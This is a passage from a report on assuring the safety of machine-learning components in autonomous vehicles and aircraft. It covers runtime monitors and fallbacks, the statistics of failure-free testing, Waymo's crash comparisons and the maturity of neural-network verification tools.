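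1. Collect data in the first environment and calculate a range for each error rate, to allow for the limited number of samples.
2. Choose the worst rates within those ranges and calculate the lowest possible chance of a safe run.
3. Collect data in the new environment and calculate the probability that its error rates fall within the old ranges.

The result gives a lower bound on the chance of a safe run and a level of confidence in that bound. For example, an engineer might be 70% sure that the chance of a safe run in the new environment is at least 99%. Reporting the 99% alone would be misleading.

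The researchers first tried this on a simulated vehicle that had to reach a target without hitting a barrier, with only a noisy estimate of where the target was. The guaranteed chance of success was between 69% and 84%, depending on the starting point. The vehicle succeeded in every recorded run in the original environment, so the guarantee was very pessimistic. The guarantee also depended heavily on how finely they divided the space into squares. In a separate trial, making the squares a quarter narrower raised the guaranteed chance from 4% to 70%.

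The other test was Mountain Car, a standard exercise in which a weak car must rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. A neural network estimated the car's position from noisy images. The researchers proved a 99.91% chance of reaching the goal from certain starting states, but in one of those states the car was already on the final slope and moving at top speed.

The third step, the check on the new environment, is the most useful part for deployment. For the vehicle with the noisy target, the method gave a 65% to 78% probability that an unchanged environment matched the model, and zero for ten environments with a large added error. The separation is clear, but the vehicle's success rate in those ten had already fallen from 100% to about 50% or less, a drop anyone would notice. The researchers left out smaller changes because they could not be certain whether these counted as a different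 environment. An operator moving cars from one city to the next would mostly face these smaller changes. The method also reports the median over all positions, which can be high even if the model no longer fits almost half of them.

### Monitors and fallbacks

None of these figures would justify relying on the learned component alone, so designers add a runtime monitor and a fallback. The monitor checks the system during operation and signals when it breaches an assumption or a limit. The system then switches to the fallback, a simpler behaviour such as a controlled stop. *Safer Learning-enabled Autonomous Systems* (Sharifi, 2024) describes monitors that block a learned component's output if it could be hazardous, after which a car might pull over and stop on the shoulder.

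In 1998 Seto, Sha and colleagues described the Simplex architecture, designed to let engineers safely upgrade a control system while it was running. A complex controller does the normal work. A simple controller, which engineers can verify by conventional means, takes over before the system reaches a state from which the simple controller could not recover it. The safety argument depends on the simple controller and the switch, so the complex controller can be anything, including a neural network. ASTM F3269, a standard from ASTM International, applies the same approach to aircraft under the name run-time assurance.

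A monitored system becomes hazardous if the monitor misses a failure, or if the fallback fails when the monitor calls it. Roughly:

hazard rate = (component failures per hour × chance that the monitor misses one) + (calls to the fallback per hour × chance that the fallback fails)

Suppose the learned component fails once in 1,000 hours and the monitor misses 1 failure in 100. The first term is then 1 failure per 100,000 hours. The monitor catches nearly all failures, so it calls the fallback about once in 1,000 hours. If the fallback fails once in 1,000 calls, the second term is about 1 failure per million hours.

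This result is attractive because engineers can measure a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 and a miss rate of 1 in 100 far more quickly than they could measure a rate of 1 in 100,000 directly. But the total is very sensitive to two things, as the table shows for a million hours of operation.

| Situation | Missed failures | Failed fallbacks | Total hazards |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 10 | 1 | 11 |
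| One failure in ten happens in fog, where the monitor misses all of them | 109 | 1 | 110 |
| The monitor also raises a false alarm every 10 hours | 10 | 101 | 111 |

In the fog example, the monitor still misses only 1 failure in 100 in clear weather. If its makers tested it only in clear weather, they would measure that miss rate correctly but get the hazard rate wrong by a factor of ten. The multiplication is valid only if the miss rate applies when the component has failed. Fog that blinds the network may also blind the monitor, so the monitor is often at its worst at those times. Making the monitor perfect in clear weather would remove only 9 of the 110 hazards.

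False alarms cause harm because each one triggers the fallback. A false alarm every 10 hours would trigger it unnecessarily 100,000 times in a million hours, and a fallback that fails once in 1,000 uses will fail 100 of those times. Even when the fallback works, a taxi in service for ten hours a day would stop without reason about once a day, with passengers inside and traffic behind it. Engineers can make the monitor less sensitive, but it will then miss more real failures.

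TaxiNet is a published example of both problems. In the probabilistic study, Păsăreanu and colleagues added a guard that checks the activity of neurons in the network's last layers for patterns associated with errors of more than 1 metre or 5 degrees. If it finds one, the system rejects the image and takes another. The guard passed 82.1% of the images, and the network's accuracy on heading was 76% for those images, compared with 70% for all images. By the same calculation as before, the guard reduces the chance of a wrong command in the outermost strip from 20% to 12%.

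By the published counts, the guard missed far more than 1 error in 100. TaxiNet gave the wrong heading range for 3,333 images, and the guard rejected 1,143 of them and passed the other 2,190, or 66%. It also rejected 840 images for which the range was right. The comparison is a little unfair, because the guard looks for large errors and some of the 2,190 may have been small ones close to a boundary. Even so, a guard like this reduces the risk only modestly and could not support a safety case by itself.

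In the researchers' model, the system aborts if the guard rejects ten images in a row. With 17.9% of images rejected, the chance of this is 0.179¹⁰, or about 1 in 30 million, if each image is independent of the last. The researchers found a very small chance of aborting and took it as a sign that the fail-safe mechanism works well. However, if fog causes one rejection, it will probably cause the next nine too. The real aircraft would then abort far more often than the model predicts.

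The other taxiing study tried using the derived assumption as a monitor. The assumption compares the network's output with the true position, but an aircraft that knew its true position wouldn't need the network. Păsăreanu and colleagues therefore derived a stricter version that uses only the sequence of outputs. It works because the model aircraft starts in a known position and responds to each command in exactly one way, so the commands alone determine its position. A real aircraft on a wet taxiway would gradually drift from the calculated position. The stricter monitor kept the model aircraft safe, but its chance of raising an alarm rose towards 100% as the journey got longer, for both versions of the network tested.

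### When a fallback is good enough

The approach works best when the vehicle can always reach a simple safe state in time, and engineers have verified that state. A taxiing aircraft can stop where it is, and so can the campus shuttle, which has a top speed of 20 km/h. From that speed, if the shuttle's monitor takes half a second to react and its brakes slow it at 4 m/s², it stops within 7 metres. At 110 km/h, the same monitor and brakes would need 132 metres, so the monitor would have to detect the danger much earlier.

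Sharifi, who makes the same point about warning time, trained networks to forecast safety violations in both taxiing and driving. Forecasting gives the fallback more time to act. But the forecaster is also a learned component, so somebody has to show how often it is wrong, in fog as well as in clear weather.

Fallbacks help much less when stopping is itself dangerous. An aircraft in flight cannot stop, and a car that halts in a fast lane or on a railway crossing may cause a collision. The car then needs a fallback that can perceive the surrounding traffic, change lanes and find a safe place to stop. Such a fallback is no longer a simple controller, and it may depend on the same camera and network that have just failed.

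A monitor that checks a learned component can also be hard to prove safe. A radar can check a camera's estimate of the distance to the car ahead, because it measures distance in a different way and fails in different conditions. Checking whether the network has missed a pedestrian is much harder, because a monitor that could reliably tell would have to be a better pedestrian detector than the network, and engineers would then use it as the main detector. They can add a second network with different training data or a different sensor, but they would still have to measure how often both miss the same person.

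A design can therefore be convincing for one hazard and weak for another. Vin and colleagues proved that their braking controller always commands full braking when the measured distance falls below a threshold. The proof holds however badly the camera performs, but if the measured distance is wrong, the controller may not brake when it should.

### What published guarantees take for granted

Each result in this section depends on assumptions. *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?* (Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin, 2025) gives a sense of how typical this is. It examines 104 papers from 2014 to 2024 on control, verification and runtime assurance for systems that combine software with physical machinery, and extracts 321 guarantees and 423 assumptions from them. Its definition of an assumption implies that a guarantee proved about a model holds for the real system only if the assumptions connecting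 the two are true.

They labelled each assumption by subject, sometimes with more than one label:

| Subject of the assumption | Share of labels |
|---|---|
| The model, such as how it simplifies the system and how accurate it is | 53.8% |
| External constraints, such as other road users, faults and the simulator | 19.0% |
| Physical behaviour, starting conditions and timing | 18.7% |
| Sensing and perception | 8.5% |

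Safety guarantees were the most common kind, at 27%, but a smaller share of their assumptions concerned perception than was the case for performance guarantees. Papers also rarely stated assumptions about the neural network itself, such as how much its output can change when its input changes slightly. Most treated the network as just another part of the model.

Some papers included perception in a broader assumption about the model, so a low share doesn't prove that it was overlooked. But guarantees are harder to use when they don't state their assumptions about perception separately. A regulator who reads that a car will keep its distance "provided the model is accurate" can't tell whether the model allows for snow on the camera lens. Many safety guarantees also held only for particular starting conditions, as with the Mountain Car that began near the top of the hill.

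Li and colleagues also give an example of a well-stated assumption. Their safety guarantee holds as long as the system loses no more than a fixed number of measurements in any window of a given length. Engineers can test this assumption before deployment, and a monitor can count the lost measurements in service without recognising anything in an image.

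## How much can testing and operating experience show, and how long does it take?

Many of the guarantees in the previous section depend on a failure rate, such as how often a monitor misses an error or the brakes respond too weakly. The direct way to learn such a rate is to run the system and count failures. A very safe system may have no failures to count, so engineers need to know how much they can conclude from a record without failures.

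### How long a clean record has to be

Suppose a system fails with probability p on each trial, such as an hour of flight or a mile of driving. If the trials are independent, so the result of one doesn't affect the next, the chance of n trials in a row without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ.

To claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below p, an engineer needs so many clean trials that a system with failure rate p would get through them all no more than 5% of the time:

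(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, which means n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p. Since ln(0.05) is about −3, n is roughly 3/p. Claiming a failure rate below 1 in 1,000 therefore takes about 3,000 trials without a failure.

This means that a system with a failure rate of p or higher would have had at most a 5% chance of producing such a good record, not that the system has a 95% probability of being safe.

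The table applies the rule to the aviation ceilings.

| Ceiling per hour | Failure-free hours needed | One unit running nonstop | 1,000 units running nonstop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 (minor) | 3,000 | 4 months | 3 hours |
| 1 in 100,000 (major) | 300,000 | 34 years | 12.5 days |
| 1 in 10 million (hazardous) | 30 million | 3,400 years | 3.4 years |
| 1 in a billion (catastrophic) | 3 billion | 340,000 years | 340 years |

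Good systems can also easily fail the test. A system that fails exactly as often as the ceiling allows has only a 5% chance of passing. One that fails half as often has a 22% chance, and one that fails a tenth as often has a 74% chance. A system can still pass after a failure, but one failure raises the requirement from 3/p to about 4.7/p, and two raise it to about 6.3/p.

### Why testing cannot reach one in a billion

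Butler and Finelli, at NASA's Langley Research Center, did a similar calculation in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). Their target was one failure in a billion ten-hour flights, which is ten times stricter than the one in the table. A system that only just met this target would run for an average of 10 billion hours before failing. Even with 10,000 copies running at once, testers would wait an average of 114 years to see one failure. Littlewood and Strigini came to a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993).

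Butler and Finelli also considered whether developers could extrapolate from earlier failure rates. Developers test a program until it fails, fix the bug and resume testing, and the failure rate usually drops with each fix. A reliability growth model fits a curve to those rates to predict the next one. In an experiment by other researchers, one program's chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the developers would have to remove 23 bugs to meet the target. By then failures would be so rare that finding the 23rd bug alone would take 340,000 years.

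Running tests faster than real time helps only if the system is idle most of the time. Butler and Finelli calculated that a system with one input a day could meet the target after 1.3 years of testing if each input took a tenth of a second to test. But a flight control system handles ten or more inputs every second, so it has no idle time to skip, and neither does a car that continuously processes camera images.

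### Road deaths and injuries

Car makers have an easier target, because human drivers crash far more often than once in a billion hours. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the US research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far a driverless fleet would have to drive to show that it was as safe as human drivers. Road crashes in the United States killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles in 2013, so by the 3/p rule the fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death.

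A real fleet will have some fatal crashes, so *Driving to Safety* also calculates the miles needed to measure its death rate. Estimating the rate to within 20% takes about 96 deaths, since (1.96/0.2)² = 96, where 1.96 is the standard multiplier for 95% confidence. At the human rate, 96 deaths correspond to 8.8 billion miles. Showing that a fleet is safer than human drivers takes even more miles if it is only 20% safer.

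| Claim, with 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rate is no higher than the human rate (no events during the test) | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The rate, if similar to the human rate, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| The fleet is safer than human drivers, if it is truly 20% safer | 11.3 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

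The last row gives the fleet an 80% chance of passing. If its death rate were only 5% lower than the human rate, the requirement would rise to 215 billion miles. A large improvement takes far fewer miles to show. By the 6.3/p figure, a fleet could have two deaths in about 580 million miles and still show with 95% confidence that its death rate is below the human rate. A fleet with one-fifth of the human death rate would have an 87% chance of having two or fewer deaths over that distance.

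These totals are calculated as if the death rate for human drivers were known and fixed, but it fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, and RAND gives 1.12 for 2015. Kalra and Paddock note that allowing for this uncertainty would raise the totals further.

### From miles to years

Converting a mileage into calendar time takes one division:

days needed = required miles / (number of vehicles × miles per vehicle per day)

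A fleet of 1,000 vehicles, each driving 150 miles a day, would take 1,833 days, or about five years, to drive 275 million miles. Kalra and Paddock assumed 100 cars, more than any company had at the time, running day and night at 25 miles per hour.

Fleets have since grown. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, reported just over 220 million miles without a human driver through March 2026 (Waymo, 2026). It now reports 271.3 million through June, so it is adding about 50 million miles a quarter.

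| Required miles | Kalra and Paddock's 100 cars | 1,000 cars at 150 miles a day | Waymo's pace in spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 161 million (injuries, 20% safer) | 7.3 years | 2.9 years | 10 months |
| 275 million (no deaths) | 12.5 years | 5 years | 1.4 years |
| 8.8 billion (death rate to within 20%) | 400 years | 161 years | 44 years |
| 11.3 billion (deaths, 20% safer) | 518 years | 207 years | 57 years |

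A bigger fleet accumulates miles faster, but testing across seasons still takes just as long. A thousand cars driven through one winter have been tested only in that winter's conditions, so their miles are less varied than one might expect from the total.

The test also puts people at risk. If the cars were as dangerous as human drivers, about three people would die over 275 million miles. A company with a fleet large enough to collect this evidence has in effect already deployed the cars.

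### After a software update

The 3/p rule assumes that the failure rate stays the same throughout the test. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) therefore accepts test miles as evidence for a reliability claim only if they were all driven with the same software version. Companies update the software in their cars far too often to meet this condition.

Suppose a fleet drives 4 million miles a week, roughly what Waymo reports, and its maker changes the software every six weeks. Each version then drives 24 million miles before the next one replaces it and the count restarts from zero. If nobody dies in those 24 million miles, the 3/p rule supports a claim that the death rate is at most 12.5 per 100 million miles, which is more than eleven times the human rate.

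Discarding all earlier test and operating experience after an update is too strict if the old and new versions are very similar. If only the route planner has changed, engineers can argue that the car brakes as well as before. This kind of argument is harder to make after retraining a network because any of its behaviour may change. For example, it may become better at recognising cyclists but slightly worse at recognising wheelchairs.

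Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, suggest one reason the overall rate might stay constant anyway. If a simple safety subsystem prevents most accidents and its own software doesn't change, changes to the network may matter less. They call this only a first approximation, since an updated network may lead the subsystem into different situations. They also point out that a fatal crash would probably force a redesign, and the data on deaths would then apply only to the old design.

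Some newer statistical methods give partial credit for miles driven before an update. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) cites examples, including one that assumes the update was an improvement, an assumption that still has to be justified.

### Starting from earlier evidence

The 3/p rule ignores everything engineers knew before the test. Bayesian inference includes that knowledge in a prior, which assigns probabilities to the possible failure rates, and updates those probabilities as results come in. Ordinary Bayesian methods need a complete prior, but nobody can justify one for a new kind of car. When failures are rare, the assumptions an assessor invents to complete the prior can determine the result.

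Conservative Bayesian inference needs only a partial prior. In Zhao and colleagues' version, an assessor states a confidence θ that the car meets an engineering goal ε, a failure rate well below the rate p that the test has to rule out. The method then considers every prior consistent with that statement and uses the one that gives the least favourable result. In a test without failures, the worst case is a car that either only just meets the goal or has a failure rate only just above p. After n clean miles, the confidence that the rate is no higher than p is at least

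θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

In their example, p is the human death rate and the goal is a car 100 times safer. The table shows how many miles without a death are needed to raise the confidence to 95%. The 10% and 90% rows are Zhao and colleagues' results, and the other two follow from the formula.

| Confidence before the test that the car meets the goal | Miles without a death |
|---|---|
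| 10% | 476 million |
| 50% | 273 million |
| 90% | 69 million |
| 95% | None |

A strong prior cuts the required driving to 69 million miles, a quarter of the 275 million from the 3/p rule, while a weak prior raises the 275 million by nearly three quarters. In the last row, an assessor who starts out 95% confident needs no test at all, which shows the danger of relying on a prior. No feasible road test could have shown that a car is 100 times safer than human drivers, so the 90% confidence in the strong prior has to come from other evidence. Zhao and colleagues have in mind the verification of a simple safety subsystem. A regulator who receives such a claim should spend more time examining the basis for the 90% than the record of the 69 million miles.

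An assessor may also doubt that the tests are independent. If a car keeps driving the same quiet loop, a thousand laps may provide little more evidence than ten. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) applies conservative Bayesian inference to this problem. It finds that once the assessor allows for possible similarity between tests, a long enough run without failures starts to reduce confidence, probably because a perfect record is also consistent with tests that were all alike. A few failures can allow confidence to grow again.

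Missing detail in the records can also cause problems. Salako and Muhammad give the example of a monitor that makes 50,000 decisions and gets four wrong, with two false alarms and two missed hazards. A log that records only "four failures" would look the same if all four were missed hazards. They found that assessors who use such coarse data can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions even when they try to be cautious.

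Even a detailed log may not show which decisions were wrong. If the monitor makes the car brake and no crash follows, the braking may have prevented one or been unnecessary. Engineers have to reconstruct what would have happened without the braking, usually in a simulator.

### Simulation and rare events

A simulator can run many virtual cars at once and repeat dangerous situations without hurting anyone. But simulating ordinary traffic wastes most of the computation, because almost nothing goes wrong in it. Importance sampling reduces this waste by making dangerous situations more common in the simulator and then correcting the results for how often those situations actually occur.

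Suppose low sun affects 1 drive in 10,000. Engineers simulate 2,000 drives and put low sun in half of them, and 50 of those 1,000 drives end in a failure. Low sun is 5,000 times as common in the simulator as on the road, so each failure counts as only 1/5,000, or 0.0002. The estimated rate of low-sun failures is

50 × 0.0002 / 2,000 = 0.000005

or 1 in 200,000 drives. To see 50 such failures on real roads, the engineers would need about 10 million drives.

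The saving is real only if the simulator is right about how often low sun occurs and how the car behaves in it. If low sun affects 1 drive in 1,000 rather than the assumed 1 in 10,000, the true failure rate is ten times the estimate. If real glare causes a failure in 20% of low-sun drives and simulated glare in only 5%, the estimate is too low by a factor of four. More simulated runs would make the estimate more precise but would not correct either error.

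Engineers can check a simulator against recordings of real drives. They have plenty of recordings of ordinary traffic but very few of the rarest events, which are where they most need to check the simulator. Salako and Muhammad note that importance sampling and similar methods typically require validated models or other detailed inputs.

Importance sampling also finds only the failures that engineers know to look for. Suppose the car in the example has an unsuspected fault that causes a failure in 1 in 10,000 ordinary drives. The 1,000 simulated drives without low sun would have a 90% chance of missing it, even though it causes 20 times as many failures on the road as low sun does.

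Waymo has used simulation to study deaths because it has too few real miles to study them directly. It reconstructed fatal crashes involving human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated its own system in the drivers' place. The system avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started it, and 82% of crashes when it replaced the other driver. This is encouraging evidence that the system can avoid the kinds of crashes people have. The study can't be used to find new kinds that only a driverless car would cause, because the sample contains none.

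### Waymo's record

Waymo drove its 271.3 million miles in Phoenix (92 million), the San Francisco Bay Area (82 million), Los Angeles (67 million), Austin (21 million) and Atlanta (9 million). The crash counts come from reports that Waymo is legally required to file with the US federal road safety regulator. The table compares Waymo's crashes per million miles with those of human drivers on similar streets, regardless of who was at fault.

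| Outcome | Waymo | Human drivers | Reduction | 95% confidence interval for the reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% | 77% to 85% |

The published figures imply about 3 crashes with serious injury or death, where human drivers would have had 58. Chance alone can't plausibly explain such a large difference, even though 3 is a small count. The intervals in the table come from a standard Poisson calculation that uses the implied counts and treats the human rate as exact.

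The comparison could still be misleading if the human benchmark is wrong. Human drivers have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix, so a national average would be a poor standard for either city. Waymo uses police records from the counties where it operates, leaves out freeways and gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most. It doesn't adjust for the time of day, although crash rates are higher late at night.

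Waymo also raises the human injury rate to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that people don't report to the police. Without this correction, the human rate would be about 2.6 and the reduction 74% instead of 82%. The other two rows don't include this correction, so it cannot explain the result.

The benchmark includes drunk and distracted drivers and people in old cars. It is the right benchmark for estimating how many crashes Waymo prevents on today's roads, but a sober, attentive driver in a new car would be a tougher one. Nobody knows how many miles such drivers cover, so their crash rate can't be calculated directly. Insurance data allow a partial comparison. In a study of 25 million miles with the reinsurer Swiss Re, Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than drivers in general and 90% fewer than drivers of recent models.

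Scientific journals have peer-reviewed earlier versions of the crash comparison. eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good* summarises the latest of these, which covered 56.7 million miles and found 85% fewer suspected serious injuries. Waymo staff did much of this research, but the company publishes the data so others can repeat the calculations.

The improvement also varies by type of crash. Waymo had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with 404 expected for human drivers. It had 88 rear-end injury crashes, compared with 169 expected for human drivers. Rear-end crashes make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes, but the comparison ignores fault, so the totals don't show how often Waymo's car was hit from behind.

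According to Quartz (2026), analysts consider the data limited because the cars drove only on pre-mapped urban roads. The five cities also get very little snow. The figures cover every software version Waymo has used, and they describe the whole service, including the staff who advise the cars remotely in confusing situations. They are good evidence about that service in those cities, but much weaker evidence about how a new version would perform on a freeway or in a Minnesota winter.

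### Which outcomes the mileage can resolve

Rarer outcomes take more miles to assess. At the human rates in the table, the 3/p rule requires 0.8 million miles without an injury of any kind, or 14 million without a serious one. One of Waymo's early studies covered 7.1 million miles, over which human drivers would have had about 1.5 crashes with serious injury or death, so even a record with no such crashes would have proved little about how often Waymo's cars have them. Waymo could measure its effect on serious injuries only after it had driven many more miles without a human driver.

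Figures for a single city can still cover too few miles to be conclusive. Waymo had no crashes with serious injury or death in Atlanta, which it reports on its page as a 100% reduction. Human drivers would average about 1.9 such crashes over the same 8.6 million miles, and would have none about 15% of the time by chance.

Waymo says it has driven too few miles for a statistically significant result on deaths alone, so it counts deaths together with serious injuries. At the national rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would have caused about three deaths over Waymo's total mileage, though this comparison is rough because the national rate includes freeways and country roads. Waymo's total is just short of the 275 million miles it would need to drive without any deaths to show that its death rate is no higher than the national one.

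The large drop in serious injuries makes a drop in deaths likely but does not prove one, because a system could avoid most serious crashes and still have a rare fault that kills people at high speed. At its pace in spring 2026, Waymo would reach 580 million miles around the start of 2028. That would probably be enough to show a lower death rate if its cars cause deaths at one-fifth the rate of human drivers, but only as an average over all the software versions used for those miles.

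## How ready are the verification methods, and how fast are they improving?

A regulator considering whether to wait for a better verification method needs to know roughly how mature that method is and how quickly it is improving. Waymo's mileage grows at a fairly steady rate, so anyone can estimate when it will support a claim about deaths. It is much harder to predict when proofs or closed-loop analysis will support a claim about a whole car.

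### Readiness levels

Engineers often describe a technology's maturity with technology readiness levels, a scale that NASA began developing in the 1970s and that now has nine levels. At level 1, researchers have observed a basic principle. At level 4, a component works in the laboratory, and at level 6, a prototype works in a relevant environment, such as a vacuum chamber for a spacecraft part. At level 9, the technology has worked in a real mission.

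*Technology Readiness Levels for Machine Learning Systems* (Lavin et al., 2022) adapts the technology readiness scale to machine learning. Its levels run from 0, where a team only has an idea to explore, to 9, deployment. The team must pass a review before each move up, and the reviewers examine the data as well as the code. A system can also move back down. For example, a model that fails when engineers connect it to the rest of the product may return to an earlier research stage.

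Both scales rate the deployed technology. Its verification method needs a separate rating because the two can be at very different stages. Waymo's cars carry passengers every day, so they are at level 9, yet nobody can prove that their networks recognise pedestrians. A verification tool can also be mature as software but of little use to a regulator. α,β-CROWN is freely available and has repeatedly won its field's main competition, but a proof that one photograph keeps its label when it is slightly altered doesn't cover any other photograph.

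Ellis, Wigness and Fiondella (2023), in *A Mapping of Assurance Techniques for Learning Enabled Autonomous Systems*, sorted the available techniques by the stage of engineering they serve. They found no framework for assessing how thorough the techniques are or how they compare. Such assessment is difficult partly because the techniques apply to different things. Some need access to the code or a model of the system and work best on single components. Others use only inputs and outputs and are often better for whole systems.

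### Six tests for a verification method

Six questions cover most of what a regulator would want to know about a method:

1. Soundness: are its results true, at whatever confidence it claims?
2. Scale: does it work on systems as large as the one awaiting approval?
3. Relevance: does the property it establishes rule out a real hazard?
4. Assumptions: can engineers check that its assumptions hold, before and during use?
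5. Replication: have people other than its developers confirmed that it works?
6. Use: has a regulator relied on it when approving a real system?

The table shows how the methods in the last three sections rate on these tests. The ratings are the author's judgements, and someone else could reasonably rate several methods one step higher or lower.

| Method | Soundness | Scale | Relevance | Assumptions | Replication | Use |
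|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network proofs | Partly: 8 of 13 tools had errors in 2026 | Partly: full input ranges only for small controllers | Partly: strong for ACAS Xu, weak for pixel changes | Yes: engineers can check whether an input is in the proved set | Yes: several tools solve the same public problems | No: research only so far |
| Closed-loop analysis | Partly: true of a simplified vehicle | Partly: many states, but coarse models | Yes: covers leaving the taxiway | Partly: needs images with known positions | Partly: several groups have studied taxiing | No: research only so far |
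| Probabilistic verification | Partly: true if the samples are representative | Partly: camera networks, but simple tasks | Yes: gives the chance of an accident | Partly: successive errors may not be independent | No: mostly single demonstrations | No: research only so far |
| Scenario simulation | Partly: only as accurate as the simulator | Yes: can run complete driving software | Yes: counts collisions | Partly: few recordings of rare events to check against | Partly: companies use their own simulators | Yes: as supporting evidence |
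| Runtime monitors | Partly: simple limits work, learned guards miss errors | Yes: can work beside a network of any size | Partly: good for distance, poor for missed pedestrians | Partly: fog can blind monitor and network together | Yes: many groups have built Simplex designs | Partly: an aviation standard covers them |
| Operating data | Yes: at the stated confidence | Partly: enough for injuries, too little for deaths | Yes: counts actual harm | Partly: software and cities change | Partly: outsiders can repeat Waymo's calculations | Yes: usually to extend a permission |

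Adding up these ratings would be a mistake, because a method that passed five tests but failed on relevance would be useless, however reliable its results. Scenario simulation and operating data have the most "yes" ratings, with three each, but a simulation can be wrong about the real road, and most operating data arrives only after the cars are in service.

The soundness rating for network proofs might be too high, because a correct proof about a network may not hold for the program that runs it in a car. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) concludes that existing techniques for verifying networks cannot rule out faults in that program. Its researchers wrote 912 test problems in C, with networks of up to 170,000 parameters, and tried eight general-purpose software verifiers on them. Checking the program itself is a sensible approach, but 170,000 parameters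 is small for a network that processes camera images.

### What expert reviews call unsolved

The National Academies found that formal methods can certify a network's robustness only to very restricted kinds of change and do not scale to large, deep networks. Verification therefore has to rely on testing. The finding about scale is now slightly too strong, since α,β-CROWN has proved properties of VGG-16, which has 138 million parameters. But those properties concern small changes to single images, so the limit on kinds of change still holds.

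Recognising that an object is new is one problem on the National Academies' list that faster computers would not solve. A network learns only the features it needs for its training task. If height alone was enough to tell the vans from the buses in the training images, the network may represent very little except height, and a van with a ladder sticking out behind it will look like any other van. More varied training images make this less likely, but nobody can guarantee that they include every way a new object might differ.

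Other problems would remain even if perception were perfect. *Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems* (Leahy, Asgari and colleagues, 2024) gives the view of a working group of the engineering society IEEE. The group deliberately left out the verification of AI and still had a long list of open problems.

The first is writing the requirements. People expect a driver to behave reasonably, but engineers don't know how to turn "reasonable" into something they can check. Even a precise requirement may need more work, such as the group's example of a limit of one accident per million hours in daylight on major highways. By the 3/p rule, testing this directly would take 3 million hours without an accident, or 300 days for 1,000 cars driving ten hours a day, and the cars would be unverified the whole time. Engineers therefore have to break the limit down into requirements for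 the sensors, brakes and control software. They then have to show that these together meet the original limit, which the group considers a research problem for systems that plan their own actions.

Leahy and colleagues also point out that detecting a fault doesn't settle what to do about it. If a car's brakes weaken, a monitor can detect it, but something else has to choose between braking earlier, avoiding hazardous conditions and stopping altogether. Engineers have to verify that choice too.

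In the most recent review, *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems*, Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues (2026) report on a June 2024 workshop of 30 specialists. They describe the assurance of autonomous systems as unresolved, but say that industry could already deal with some of the challenges by adopting known academic techniques. Some of the delay therefore comes from training and habit, and a regulator could shorten it by asking for those techniques.

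One case study is a robot arm for catching space debris. Researchers wrote 20 requirements for it, including choosing a good place to grip and avoiding collisions, and checked them partly by proof and partly with runtime monitors. The monitors caught faults that the researchers introduced on purpose. But some requirements that the arm appeared to meet in simulation were a problem for the physical hardware. The same could happen with a car that has passed only simulated tests.

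EASA, the European aviation regulator, ran a research project called MLEAP from 2022 to 2024 to find ways for applicants to show that a learned component is fit for approval. It concentrated on three questions: whether the data represent the operating conditions, how well a network performs on new data, and how stable its outputs are. For the second question, mathematicians can calculate an upper limit on a network's error rate on new data, but for large networks this limit is often above 100% and so has no practical use.

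### How fast are the proof tools improving?

ACAS Xu provides the best long-term comparison because researchers have tested verification tools on the same 45 small networks since 2017. For one property, Reluplex took more than two hours per network on average and gave no answer for four of them. In 2026, three tools solved every ACAS Xu problem, taking under two minutes on each. They were at least 70 times faster on average than Reluplex for that property, though partly because of better hardware.

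The yearly competition, VNN-COMP, should give a broader view. The first edition, in 2020, had no common hardware or file format. The organisers introduced both in 2021, then raised the penalty for wrong answers after 2022, split the benchmarks into two tracks in 2024 and stopped awarding points for speed in 2025. Scores from different years are therefore not comparable. The last two editions are the most alike, and even they are hard to compare:

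| Main track | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | 7 | 13 |
| Benchmarks | 16 | 24 |
| Instances solved by α,β-CROWN | 2,575 | 3,164 |
| Instances solved by PyRAT | 2,092 | 2,679 |
| Instances solved by nnenum | 1,596 | 1,378 |
| Tools with incorrect results or missing counterexamples | 3 | 8 |

α,β-CROWN solved 589 more instances in 2026, but it also had eight more benchmarks to work on. The tool nnenum entered more benchmarks than in 2025 and solved fewer instances. Neither change shows whether the tool got better.

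The number of wrong answers is also hard to interpret. When Kaulen and colleagues rescored the 2025 answers with a small numerical tolerance, the total number of wrong results rose from 62 to 495. The 2025 and 2026 reports list the same version of NeuralSAT's code, yet the tool had 5 wrong results in 2025 and 94 in 2026. If the listing is correct, the new problems and rules exposed errors that the old ones had missed. So when a developer offers a regulator a clean competition record as evidence of soundness, the tool may still have errors that the competition didn't expose.

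Many of the problems are also easy. A researcher entered a deliberately minimal tool, SuperSimple, which searches for a counterexample, tries a basic bound calculation and then stops. It solved 1,551 of the 3,373 instances, or 46%. Other problems are still hard. α,β-CROWN ran out of time on 2,994 of 60,000 robustness problems for image networks, or about 5%, although it had 1,000 seconds for each and the networks had been trained in a way meant to make proofs easier.

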